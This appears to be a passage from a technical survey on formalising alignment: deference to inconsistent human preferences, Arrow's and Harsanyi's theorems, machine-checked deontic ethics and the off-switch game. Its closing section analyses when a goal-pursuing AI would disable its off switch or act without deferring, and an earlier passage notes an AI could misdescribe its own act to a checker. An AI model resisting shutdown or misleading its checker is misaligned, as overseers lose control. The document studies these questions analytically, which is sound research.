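Every deference clause takes the human's preference relation H as an input. `RespectsSafe`, the definition over safe options, accepts any relation as H, and an AI that ranks options exactly as H does always satisfies it. But the result about which expected-utility AIs satisfy it assumes that a utility function represents the human's ranking of safe options. Many people's choices fit no utility function, and an AI cannot always follow such a person and also satisfy the vNM axioms.

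The definition has two parts. Weak deference requires the AI to find p at least as good as q whenever the human does. Strict deference requires an AI with complete preferences to strictly prefer p to q whenever the human does. Both parts apply to every lottery in the examples below because none of the outcomes is a catastrophe.

### Allais's paradox

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices between lotteries over sums of money. An AI's utility function can assign 0 to winning nothing, a to winning 1 million and 1 to winning 5 million.

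| Choice | Lottery | Nothing | 1 million | 5 million | AI's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certain million | 0 | 1 | 0 | a |
| 1 | Mixed gamble | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.89a + 0.10 |
| 2 | 11 percent chance of 1 million | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11a |
| 2 | 10 percent chance of 5 million | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Many people take the certain million in choice 1, because the mixed gamble could leave them with nothing. In choice 2 they take the 10 percent chance, because the odds are almost the same and the prize is five times as large. To agree with them in both choices, the AI needs a > 0.89a + 0.10, which simplifies to 0.11a > 0.10, for choice 1 and 0.11a < 0.10 for choice 2. No value of a satisfies both, so no vNM AI can strictly defer to these people.

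The conflict comes from the independence axiom, under which a part shared by both lotteries should not affect the choice between them. Both lotteries in choice 1 include an 89 percent chance of a million, and both in choice 2 include an 89 percent chance of nothing. Without these shared parts, the two choices are identical.

Weak deference is possible only if 0.11a is exactly 0.10, so a = 10/11. The AI is then indifferent in both choices, although the person had a clear preference in each. Suppose the person also finds the certain million at least as good as a 95 percent chance of 5 million. Then a must be at least 0.95, which is more than 10/11. Weak deference is then possible only if we drop the calculation's assumption that the AI prefers 5 million to nothing, and the AI must be indifferent between all these lotteries, including nothing and 5 million.

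If a formal definition requires an AI both to satisfy the vNM axioms and to defer strictly to a person whose preferences violate them, no AI can meet it, and every theorem that assumes it is vacuously true. Lean's `#print axioms` would not reveal the problem, because the contradiction is in the theorem's hypotheses.

People who train AI on human choices usually allow for mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person chooses c depends on its expected utility:

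$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{EU}(c,u))$$

β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. But random mistakes do not explain Allais's choices. The certain million has a higher expected utility than the mixed gamble by 0.11a − 0.10, and the 11 percent chance has a higher expected utility than the 10 percent chance by the same amount. The model therefore predicts that equal shares of people will choose the certain million and the 11 percent chance, whatever a and β are. If 70 percent chose the certain million and 30 percent chose the 11 percent chance, the best fit would predict 50 percent for each, the same as if people chose at random.

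A theorist can keep the axioms by treating winning nothing and winning nothing after turning down a certain million as different outcomes. Suppose the second outcome has utility −1 and a is 0.9. The certain million then has utility 0.9 and the mixed gamble has expected utility 0.10 + 0.801 − 0.01 = 0.891, while the 10 percent chance still has a higher expected utility than the 11 percent chance, 0.10 against 0.099. This may describe people's feelings well, but somebody would have to add an outcome to X for everything a person might regret.

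### Cycles and options that a person cannot compare

Suppose a person has the circular preferences from the money pump: tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. An AI with transitive preferences cannot share all three preferences. Under weak deference, it must be indifferent among the three drinks. This argument uses only transitivity, so it also applies to an AI with lexicographic utilities.

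Indifference between three drinks does little harm, but a longer cycle can do more harm. Suppose someone would always give up one more minute of sleep for a penny, but would not give up an eight-hour night for £4.80. The 480 one-minute trades and the refusal form a cycle. A transitive AI that weakly defers to this person must be indifferent between a full night's sleep and £4.80 with no sleep.

People may also be unable to compare two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may think that neither option is better, but also that the two are not equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people.

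A gap causes no contradiction, because `RespectsSafe` lets the AI rank such a pair in any way. But that permits too much, since an AI that steers everyone towards staying satisfies the definition, and so does one that steers everyone towards moving.

The AI cannot treat every gap in the person's preferences as a tie. Suppose a slightly lower risk of poverty would make staying better than before, but the person still could not compare it with moving. If the AI is indifferent between moving and each version of staying, then by transitivity it is indifferent between the two versions of staying. This violates strict deference, since the person prefers the improved version. An AI that can compare everything must therefore prefer one option in at least one pair that the person cannot compare.

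One could add a clause requiring the AI to have a preference gap wherever the human has one, but no AI with complete preferences could satisfy it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think completeness is the axiom to give up. They warn that AI systems might otherwise reliably promote some outcomes over others before people have decided which they prefer.

### Arrow's theorem

An AI that serves many people needs a single H built from all their preferences. Combining those preferences by majority vote can produce a cycle even if every voter is consistent. Suppose Ann ranks tea above coffee above juice, Bob ranks coffee above juice above tea, and Cat ranks juice above tea above coffee. Two of the three prefer tea to coffee, two prefer coffee to juice, and two prefer juice to tea.

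The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. The theorem is about any rule that takes everybody's rankings and returns one ranking for the group. All the rankings are complete and transitive, and may include ties. There are finitely many people and at least three alternatives. The rule must satisfy two conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if everyone ranks x strictly above y, so does the group.
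- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the group ranks x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

Any such rule has a dictator, a person whose strict preferences the group always shares. John Geanakoplos found a short proof.

1. If everyone puts z at the very top or very bottom of their ranking, so does the group. Suppose instead that the group ranks some x at least as high as z, and z at least as high as some y. Move y just above x in everyone's ranking. Since z is at one end of each ranking, y need not pass z, so by independence the group still ranks x at least as high as z and z at least as high as y. But everyone now ranks y above x, so by unanimity the group must as well, which is a contradiction.
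2. Start with z at the bottom of everyone's ranking, and so of the group's. Move it to the top of one person's ranking at a time. By step 1, the group's ranking of z must jump from bottom to top when some particular person changes. Call this person pivotal for z.
3. The pivotal person for z decides every pair of alternatives that does not include z. Suppose they rank x above y. Put z between x and y in their ranking, and leave it at the top or bottom of everyone else's, where it was at the jump. Everyone now ranks x against z as they did just before the jump, so the group ranks x above z. Everyone ranks z against y as they did just after it, so the group ranks z above y, and therefore x above y. By independence, moving z did not affect this.
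4. The pivotal person for y decides the pair x and z. But the pivotal person for z changed how the group ranked that pair, so the two must be the same person, who therefore decides every pair.

### What mechanising Arrow's theorem revealed

Nipkow's *Social Choice Theory in HOL* describes formalising this proof of Arrow's theorem in Isabelle/HOL in 2002. It took about 350 lines, compared with a page and a half on paper. Wiedijk's *Formalizing Arrow's theorem* describes an independent version from 2007 in Mizar, a proof assistant based on set theory. Souther's *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2021) announced a Lean version written with Benjamin Davidson. *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes the theorem in a Lean library for computational economics, which has over 1,300 theorems and lemmas and adds no axioms of its own.

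Arrow's impossibility theorem survived, but several published proofs of it had errors. According to *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (2023), Julian Blau found minor mistakes in Arrow's original proofs, which led Arrow to adjust the theorem's conditions. In 1979 Richard Routley wrote that the standard textbook proofs were invalid too. When Nipkow checked, Routley's paper had three citations and Arrow's book had more than 5,000.

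Step 1 above contains a gap that both Nipkow and Wiedijk found. The argument moves y above x, but nothing guarantees that x and y are different alternatives. If the group ranks x level with z, y could be x itself. Nipkow fixed this by bringing in another alternative, which took about 20 lines. He also found missing cases in another of Geanakoplos's proofs and wrote to him about them in 2002. The version published in 2005 still omitted one, and a 2007 textbook chapter by Noam Nisan also had a missing case.

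Formalisation also showed that the exact wording of the conditions matters. Wiedijk first read unanimity as a condition on weak preference, so that if everyone finds y at least as good as x, the group does too. Arrow's theorem is false under that reading, because a rule that always ranks all alternatives equally satisfies the conditions and has no dictator. Wiedijk noticed the mistake because he could not complete the proof. Weak deference has the same flaw, since an AI that is indifferent between all alternatives satisfies it. The formal statement also made clear that the dictator controls only strict preferences. If the dictator is indifferent between two alternatives, the group may still prefer one of them.

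By contrast, the proof assistant did not check the informal remarks around the proof. Wiedijk writes that allowing infinitely many people makes no difference to the theorem. But *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) describes Peter Fishburn's theorem that Arrow's conditions do not require a dictator when there are infinitely many people.

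Some assumptions are easy to miss because they are in the types rather than the hypotheses. The type of Wiedijk's rule requires it to accept every possible combination of rankings and always return a complete, transitive one. In the library by Bei and colleagues, the structure `Pref` requires preferences to be complete and transitive, so theorems about `Pref` do not apply to people whose preferences contain a cycle or a gap.

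Nipkow also derived the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in Isabelle. The theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from everyone's rankings. If any of three or more alternatives can win, and nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking, the rule is a dictatorship.

This matters for AI systems trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and developers train the model on a score fitted to those comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that combining many people's comparisons in this way is equivalent to the Borda count. In a Borda count over four drinks, each voter gives 3 points to their favourite, then 2, 1 and 0 to the others in order. Suppose Ann and Bob both rank tea, coffee, juice, water, and Cat ranks coffee, tea, juice, water. Tea beats coffee by 8 points to 7. But if Cat falsely puts tea last,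 coffee wins by 7 points to 6. Cat gains by lying, and the group's ranking of tea and coffee changes although nobody changes how they rank those two.

Every rule fails somewhere, so a developer needs to know how each one fails. Holliday, Norman and Pacuit (2021) used Lean to verify properties of particular voting methods. Ciupa, Belle and Komendantskaya (2025), in *Exploring Verification Frameworks for Social Choice Alignment*, also propose verifying neural networks that model a group's moral preferences. They want to verify robustness, roughly that small changes to the input do not change the output, to help establish whether a network has formed stable clusters of social preferences. In their initial results, models were vulnerable to small changes in morally critical scenarios, and they suggest alternating verification with further training. A network that gave the same answer to every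 dilemma would be perfectly robust, so a proof of robustness would need to come with evidence that people would accept the network's answers.

### Harsanyi's sum of utilities

Arrow's rules receive only the order of each person's preferences. John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 uses preferences over lotteries, which also show how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another relative to a third. It assumes that:

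- every person's preferences satisfy the vNM axioms;
- the AI's preferences satisfy them too;
- if everyone finds p at least as good as q, so does the AI, and if someone also strictly prefers p, so does the AI. This is the ex-ante Pareto condition.

Everyone must also agree on the probabilities. Up to a shift, the AI's utility is then a weighted sum of the people's utilities, with positive weights:

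$$u_A(x) = w_1u_1(x) + w_2u_2(x) + \dots + w_nu_n(x)$$

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves this for two people who each receive a piece of fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 for each of them and a coconut 0. Suppose an apple has utility 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry 0.8 for Bob. The AI's utility is 1 if both get bananas, 0 if both get coconuts, w if Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and v if Ann gets a coconut and Bob a banana.

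Ann is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with 60 percent probability and a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut either way, nobody minds which of these Ann gets, so by Pareto the AI is indifferent too. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is therefore worth 0.6w to the AI. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth 0.8v.

The value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry follows from comparing two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, so both people are indifferent between the tosses and the AI must be too. Half the value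 of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry therefore equals half of 0.6w plus half of 0.8v, so the full value is 0.6w + 0.8v.

With only one person, Harsanyi's theorem becomes a strict version of Denti's result about an AI that follows a human in one direction, and the AI must share the person's preferences exactly. Nobody seems to have published a machine-checked proof of the theorem, though its main ingredients exist in Isabelle and Lean. According to *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, recent formalisations in economics have often focused on order-based social choice, matching, allocation and mechanism design.

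Harsanyi's theorem does not apply if even one person makes Allais's choices, and a population of millions almost certainly includes such a person. If the four lotteries affect only that person's winnings and everyone else is indifferent, the Pareto condition requires the AI to share both of that person's strict preferences, which no vNM AI can do.

Some critics reject independence for the AI because of fairness. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single dose of a cure. An AI that maximises an equally weighted sum of their utilities is indifferent between giving it to Ann, giving it to Bob and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer and therefore better, but no expected-utility AI can rank a mixture of two options, such as the coin toss, above both options.

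*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, defends summing people's utilities. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) It argues that Harsanyi's axioms are extremely basic, and that people should give up any intuitions about equality that conflict with them.

Choosing the weights is a further difficulty, because the theorem guarantees that they exist but gives no reason to choose any particular ones. Each person's utility is unique only up to scaling, so multiplying Ann's utility by 1,000 and dividing her weight by 1,000 leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that an impartial judge should imagine having an equal chance of being each person. But equal weights are meaningful only if someone has already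 decided how to compare Ann's utility with Bob's.

Amartya Sen objected for a related reason that Harsanyi's theorems are "representation theorems" with little ethical significance, because the numbers represent preferences and need not measure how well anyone's life goes. *The utilitarian relevance of the aggregation theorem* offers a formal argument in reply, but the argument assumes a separate utilitarian ranking that already values risk-free options by the sum of individual utilities. A formal definition of alignment that uses Harsanyi's sum therefore needs the weights as another input, and a proof assistant cannot check whether they are fair.

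### Are preferences the right input?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences would be the wrong target for alignment even if all these problems were solved. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a preference contains less information than whatever produced it. For example, two people may turn down the same job, one because it involves lying and the other because of the commute. H contains the same entry for both, but they would react very differently to an offer that involved more lying and a shorter commute. An AI that has only these entries has no good basis for predicting the difference.

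Preferences also change over time, which H does not represent. If someone prefers the city at 20 and the country at 60, no AI can strictly defer to both rankings. A designer could have the AI follow whatever the person currently prefers, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that it might then shift those preferences in undesirable ways. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and concluded that value alignment is an ongoing process between people and AI systems. On that view, a theorem about a fixed H and a fixed A describes at most one moment in that process.

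The third complaint is that preferences leave out norms. Most users might say they would enjoy an AI that can generate copyrighted stories, but that would not settle whether the AI should do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that people who rate responses for RLHF usually judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than report what they want for themselves. They would rather align each system with standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant, for instance, would help someone think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and might refuse to harm others.

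Defenders of preference-based alignment, including Russell, have long acknowledged that preferences change and are hard to infer from behaviour. One reply is to use informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more or had thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this handles changes caused by learning, but argue that it doesn't handle those caused by addiction, oppression or a deliberate change of values, where neither the old nor the new preferences are better informed. Using informed preferences would also make a proof depend on an H that nobody has observed.

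Another reply is that preferences can include norms. If an outcome is a whole history and not just a final state, a broken promise can count as a bad outcome, and people can have preferences about how others are treated. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that utilities over histories can express much more. But such fine-grained utilities can fit any behaviour, so observing a person would reveal little about what they value. They accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another.

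Arrow's theorem also applies to negotiated standards if people rank three or more candidate standards and a fixed rule combines their rankings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people are far more likely to agree on some principles than on one scale for every outcome, and that different AI systems can follow different standards when their effects on other people are small. This answer is good for a writing assistant but weaker for a system that could cause a catastrophe, because everyone would have to live with whichever standard its developers chose.

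## Ethical theories checked by machine

Norms such as "keep your promises" are awkward to express as a ranking of lotteries, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using preferences as the target for alignment partly because doing so neglects such norms. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, expresses norms directly. It adds an operator O to ordinary logic, where O p means that p ought to be the case. An act is forbidden if one ought not to do it, and permitted if it is not forbidden.

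### Defining a logic of duty inside Isabelle

Logicians have proposed many deontic logics and still disagree about which is best, and writing a separate theorem prover for each would take a long time. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a method that defines the logic inside Isabelle/HOL instead. A sentence becomes a function that takes a possible world, meaning a complete way things could be, and returns true or false. In the simplest deontic logic, "it ought to be that p" becomes "p is true in every ideal world". Isabelle then handles only ordinary statements about worlds, so all its existing tools work.

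The user builds three layers: the logic, an ethical or legal theory written in that logic, and particular cases. If a case gives an absurd result, the user can revise any layer, including the logic. The intended application is a checker that assesses an AI planner's suggested actions before the AI carries them out.

Two of Isabelle's tools, Sledgehammer and Nitpick, do most of the checking. Sledgehammer sends a claim to several automated provers, which search for a proof. Nitpick searches for small examples, and if it finds a few worlds and people for which all of a theory's assumptions are true, the assumptions are consistent. It can also look for a countermodel, an example in which the assumptions are true but the claim is false.

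Consistency is worth checking because a contradictory theory implies every statement, and people do miss contradictions. Nobody noticed the inconsistency in Kurt Gödel's axioms for a proof of God's existence until an automated prover found it in 2013. But consistency is a weak requirement for an ethical theory, since even the theory that everyone ought to lie all the time is consistent.

The result also depends on defining the logic correctly. A pen-and-paper proof shows that a formula is valid in one such logic, Lennart Åqvist's system E, exactly when its translation is valid in Isabelle's logic. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) gives the same kind of proof for a logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, which the studies of Gewirth and Kant below use.

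### Duties that arise from breaking other duties

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic handles some ordinary sets of duties badly. The trouble comes from contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only when someone has broken another obligation. Benzmüller and colleagues found an example in European data protection law. In the table, L means that a company processed Peter's data lawfully, and E means that it erases the data.

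| Statement | Standard deontic logic | Dyadic deontic logic |
|---|---|---|
| The company ought to process the data lawfully. | O L | O(L) |
| If it processed them unlawfully, it ought to erase them. | not-L → O E | O(E / not-L) |
| If it processed them lawfully, it ought to keep them. | O(L → not-E) | O(not-E / L) |
| It processed them unlawfully. | not-L | not-L |

The four statements are compatible in ordinary language, but their standard translations contradict each other. The second and fourth imply O E, so the company erases the data in every ideal world. The first and third imply that in every ideal world it processes the data lawfully and therefore keeps them. Standard deontic logic assumes at least one ideal world, where the company would both erase the data and keep them. Isabelle found this contradiction within milliseconds. It also proved that somebody ought to kill Mary, a person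 in the example who has nothing to do with the data.

Moving the O in either conditional avoids the contradiction but makes that conditional redundant. If the second statement becomes O(not-L → E), it follows from the first, because processing is lawful in every ideal world, so any statement beginning "if the processing was unlawful" is true there. O(not-L → the company publishes the data) follows for the same reason. If the third becomes L → O not-E, it follows from the fourth, which makes its condition false. In English, none of the four statements follows from the others.

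A dyadic deontic logic has an operator with two places, O(q / p), which means that q ought to be the case given p. In system E, a relation ranks worlds from better to worse, and O(q / p) is true if q is true in all the best worlds where p is true. A ranking of four worlds is enough to make all the statements true together:

| Rank | Processing | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawful | Kept |
| 2 | Lawful | Erased |
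| 3 | Unlawful | Erased |
| 4 | Unlawful | Kept |

In the best world of all, the data are processed lawfully and kept, while in the best world with unlawful processing they are erased. The actual world can be either of the two lowest-ranked worlds. Nitpick also found a model of the full example and a countermodel to the claim that there is a duty to kill Mary.

Even in system E, a query about what the company ought to do with Peter's data has to include the condition that the processing was unlawful. Without that condition, the first and third statements imply that the company ought to keep the data, because it does so in the best world of all. A compliance program that left the condition out would therefore give the wrong advice.

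### Gewirth's argument for human rights

The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts at all must accept that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. Gewirth called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, checked the argument in Isabelle. Its main steps are:

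1. I act for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them.
6. Every agent can reason in the same way, so every agent has this right.

Gewirth intended the argument to start from purely logical considerations, with no moral premises. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a right to something as an obligation that nobody interfere with it, and they needed three extra premises to get from step 4 to step 5. The first is that if an agent necessarily regards something as good and it is possible, then it ought to be the case, given that the agent regards it that way. The second, which they call "ought implies ought to can", is that whatever ought to be the case ought also to be possible. The third is that somebody interferes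 with a state of affairs exactly when it is not possible.

The rest of the proof is short. My well-being ought to be the case, so it ought to be possible, so nobody ought to interfere with it, which is what having a right to it means. Isabelle can verify the whole proof in under a second on a laptop.

The formalisation shows that the moral content enters through the first extra premise, the only one that derives an obligation from something that isn't an obligation. Critics who accept that people need well-being, but deny that one person's need creates duties for everyone else, can reject this premise and keep the rest. The proof gives them no reason to change their minds.

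The premise about interference is also doubtful because "exactly when" makes it work in both directions. If a flood makes someone's well-being impossible, the premise implies that some individual is interfering with it, which Gewirth would surely not have accepted. The premise cannot simply be dropped, because the proof uses it to replace "my well-being is possible" with "nobody interferes with my well-being".

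Nitpick found a model of the premises with one individual and two worlds, so the premises do not contradict one another. But because the model has only one individual, it is no evidence that the theory gives sensible answers when different people's needs conflict.

Anyone who relies on the theorem has to accept Carmo and Jones's logic as well as Gewirth's premises. *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (2020) argues that two of the logic's conditions belong to different approaches to obligation, one on which any sufficiently unrestrictive proposition is obligatory and another on which there is essentially only one obligatory proposition in each context. This conflict does not make Gewirth's premises contradictory, since Nitpick found a model.

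András Kornai has proposed Gewirth's principle as a safeguard for artificial general intelligence, arguing that an AI which recognised itself and humans as agents would be logically committed to respecting human rights. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe their work as a first step towards assessing this idea. Even if their proof is right, it concerns what a consistent agent must accept, so an AI could prove the theorem and still violate people's rights.

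### Kant's universal law test

According to Immanuel Kant, one should act only on a principle, or maxim, that one could will everyone to follow. Making a false promise to get a loan fails this test, because if everyone did it, lenders would stop believing promises. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) implemented the test in Isabelle. The implementation uses Christine Korsgaard's interpretation, in which a maxim fails if acting on it would no longer achieve its goal once everyone did so.

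| Term | Singh's definition in words |
|---|---|
| Maxim | In circumstances C, do act A for goal G. |
| Willing a maxim | Whenever C holds, the person does A. |
| Effective | The goal is achieved exactly when the person wills the maxim. |
| Not universalisable | If everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective. |
| Well-formed | At every world, C does not imply G, and C does not imply that the person does A. |
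| Universal law, added as an axiom | If a well-formed maxim is not universalisable, it is prohibited. |

Singh added the condition about well-formed maxims after finding that the axiom was inconsistent without it. The condition is meant to exclude maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", in which the circumstances already contain the act and the goal. Nitpick found a model once the condition was added.

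The formula excludes far more than that. In this logic, "C implies A" is false at a world only if C is true there and A is false. If it is false at every world, the circumstances always hold and the person never does the act. That person never wills the maxim, so it is never true that everyone wills it. "If everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective" is then vacuously true, so the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim. Singh needed a formula that requires "C implies A" to be false at some world, but the printed one requires it to be false at every world.

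The proof that lying is wrong assumes that the maxim involves lying, and that if everyone lies about something, people stop believing it. The proof steps cite neither assumption. The same steps would prove that it is wrong to take an umbrella when it rains in order to stay dry, provided that the maxim is well-formed in Singh's sense.

Singh also proves that joking is permissible, which agrees with Korsgaard's view that jokes, unlike lies, do not depend on deception. But the axiom also prohibits the joking maxim, because the proof assumes that the maxim is well-formed. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", both results can hold only if the assumptions about the joke contradict one another.

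Singh compared the system with two alternatives on eight tests drawn from the philosophical literature. The system passed all eight, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the base logic alone passed none. Some of the tests check whether a system can prohibit acts such as false promising and murder, but none requires it to permit a harmless maxim. The tests therefore could not reveal that Singh's axiom prohibits too much, the opposite fault to Li's safety clause, which excluded nothing.

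Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents a newer logic for the same test, with proofs on paper. In the main example, Karli falsely promises to repay Jan in order to get money to travel. The test supposes that Karli acts on this maxim in a world where everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. If that leads to a contradiction, the act is impermissible. The proof uses three background facts:

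- Someone else also wants travel money.
- Promising to repay brings in money only if the other person believes the promise.
- People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

In the imagined world, the other person makes a false promise, so nobody believes promises and Karli's promise cannot work. But by acting on the maxim, Karli assumes that it will work, which is a contradiction.

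The third fact is so strong that the proof doesn't need the universal law. Karli's false promise is enough to stop everyone from believing promises, so the contradiction arises even if nobody else lies. Olson acknowledges that in reality people still believe promises even though some are occasionally broken, and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic. The universal law matters in Olson's second example, in which Karli murders a rival to get a secure job, because the contradiction there depends on somebody else murdering Karli for the same reason.

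### The repugnant conclusion

Gewirth's argument and Kant's test are meant to produce duties. Isabelle can also help when several plausible judgements seem to conflict, by working out which combinations of them are consistent.

The philosopher Derek Parfit observed that if the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, then for any population of ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. He called this the repugnant conclusion. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2023) encodes a smaller version, the mere addition paradox, which compares three populations.

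| Population | People and their well-being |
|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion at 100, and another 10 billion at 50 |
| B | 20 billion people at 80 |

Three judgements about these populations are plausible. A is better than B, since otherwise we could repeat the step from A to B until we reached the repugnant conclusion. A+ is at least as good as A, since adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse. B is better than A+, since it has the same number of people, higher average welfare and no inequality. But if "at least as good as" is transitive, the last two judgements imply that B is at least as good as A, which contradicts the first.

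Larry Temkin and others have responded by giving up transitivity. Parent and Benzmüller tested whether weakening it would be enough. In their encoding, a relation ranks possible worlds, and one population is at least as good as another if the first is permissible given that one of the two exists. Permissibility depends on which worlds count as best. One rule counts a world as best if it is at least as good as every alternative, and another does so if no alternative is strictly better.

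| Condition on the ranking of worlds | Best means at least as good as all | Best means nothing is better |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Inconsistent | Inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds |
| Interval order: ties need not carry over, as when small differences are undetectable | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Quasi-transitivity: only strict betterness carries over | Consistent | Inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds |
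| Acyclicity: no circles of strict betterness | Consistent | Consistent |

A third rule, from David Lewis, gives the same results as the first. So one can keep all three judgements without giving up transitivity altogether, which Parent and Benzmüller say most people had overlooked.

The simplest ranking that satisfies acyclicity puts A above B, B above A+, and A+ level with A. The tie prevents a cycle of strict betterness, but the ranking is still open to a version of the money pump. An agent with this ranking would swap A for A+ at no cost, pay a penny to move to B, and pay another to return to A. Proving that a position is consistent does not show that it is attractive. Parent and Benzmüller leave it to philosophers to decide whether their encoding makes the repugnant conclusion easier or harder to accept.

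### Describing the situation

Before any of these systems can judge a real act, someone has to describe the act in the system's language. Singh gives the example of a military drone that could bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. The system needs a maxim that gives the circumstances (a war), the act (bombing a factory next to a hospital) and the goal (ending the fighting sooner). Leaving out the hospital would produce a different maxim, and the system could not detect the omission.

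Adding detail to a maxim can distort the result of Kant's test as much as leaving detail out. Suppose John Doe adopts the maxim "lie for easy money only if your name is John Doe". This maxim passes the test, because hardly anyone would lie even if everyone followed it. Blocking it requires treating a person's name as morally irrelevant, and Singh has no general rule for deciding which circumstances are relevant. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims for this reason, but the description of the act can cause the same problem. "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of a murder, and the test might permit the murder under that description. Olson concedes that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement, which the formal test was meant to reduce the need for.

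Singh suggests that machine learning might eventually produce the maxims. AI systems can already do some kinds of formalisation. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents translated paper proofs about programming languages, some by human experts and some by AI, into Isabelle. Moral arguments are harder to translate because they often leave important premises unstated, as Gewirth's did, so the translator has to decide which premises the author would have accepted. There is also a conflict of interest if an AI describes its own proposed act, because a checker that receives only "destroy a collection of cells" cannot detect that the cells are a person.

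## Proofs about agents that defer, accept shutdown or plan

A checker that approves or rejects an AI's acts depends on someone describing each act correctly. An off switch is another safeguard, and a person can use it without describing anything formally. But an AI that pursues a goal may have a reason to disable the switch, since the AI usually cannot achieve the goal once it has been switched off. Several researchers have tried to prove that an AI with suitable preferences would leave the switch alone, but most of these proofs have not been checked with a proof assistant. Researchers have made more use of proof assistants in planning, where they have verified programs that compute the best policy for a series of decisions.

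### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a single decision. An AI could take an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, while the AI aims to maximise value to the human but has only beliefs about U. The AI moves first and has three options.

| AI's choice | What happens | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The AI bypasses the switch and takes the action. | U |
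| Switch itself off | Nothing happens. | 0 |
| Defer | The AI proposes the action, and the human either allows it or switches the AI off. | U if the human allows it, 0 if not |

A perfectly rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the AI off. Deferring is therefore worth max(U, 0), and

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

Deferring has value max(U, 0), acting has value U, and switching off has value 0. Since max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0 for every possible U, and averaging preserves both comparisons, the AI never expects deferring to be worse than acting or switching itself off. It expects deferring to be strictly better if it thinks U could be positive and could also be negative.

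Suppose the AI believes that U is 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The AI gains 0.2 by deferring because the human would stop it in the one case where the action does harm.

The AI has to treat the human's decision as evidence about U. If lightning switched the AI off 10 percent of the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the AI would do better to act at once.

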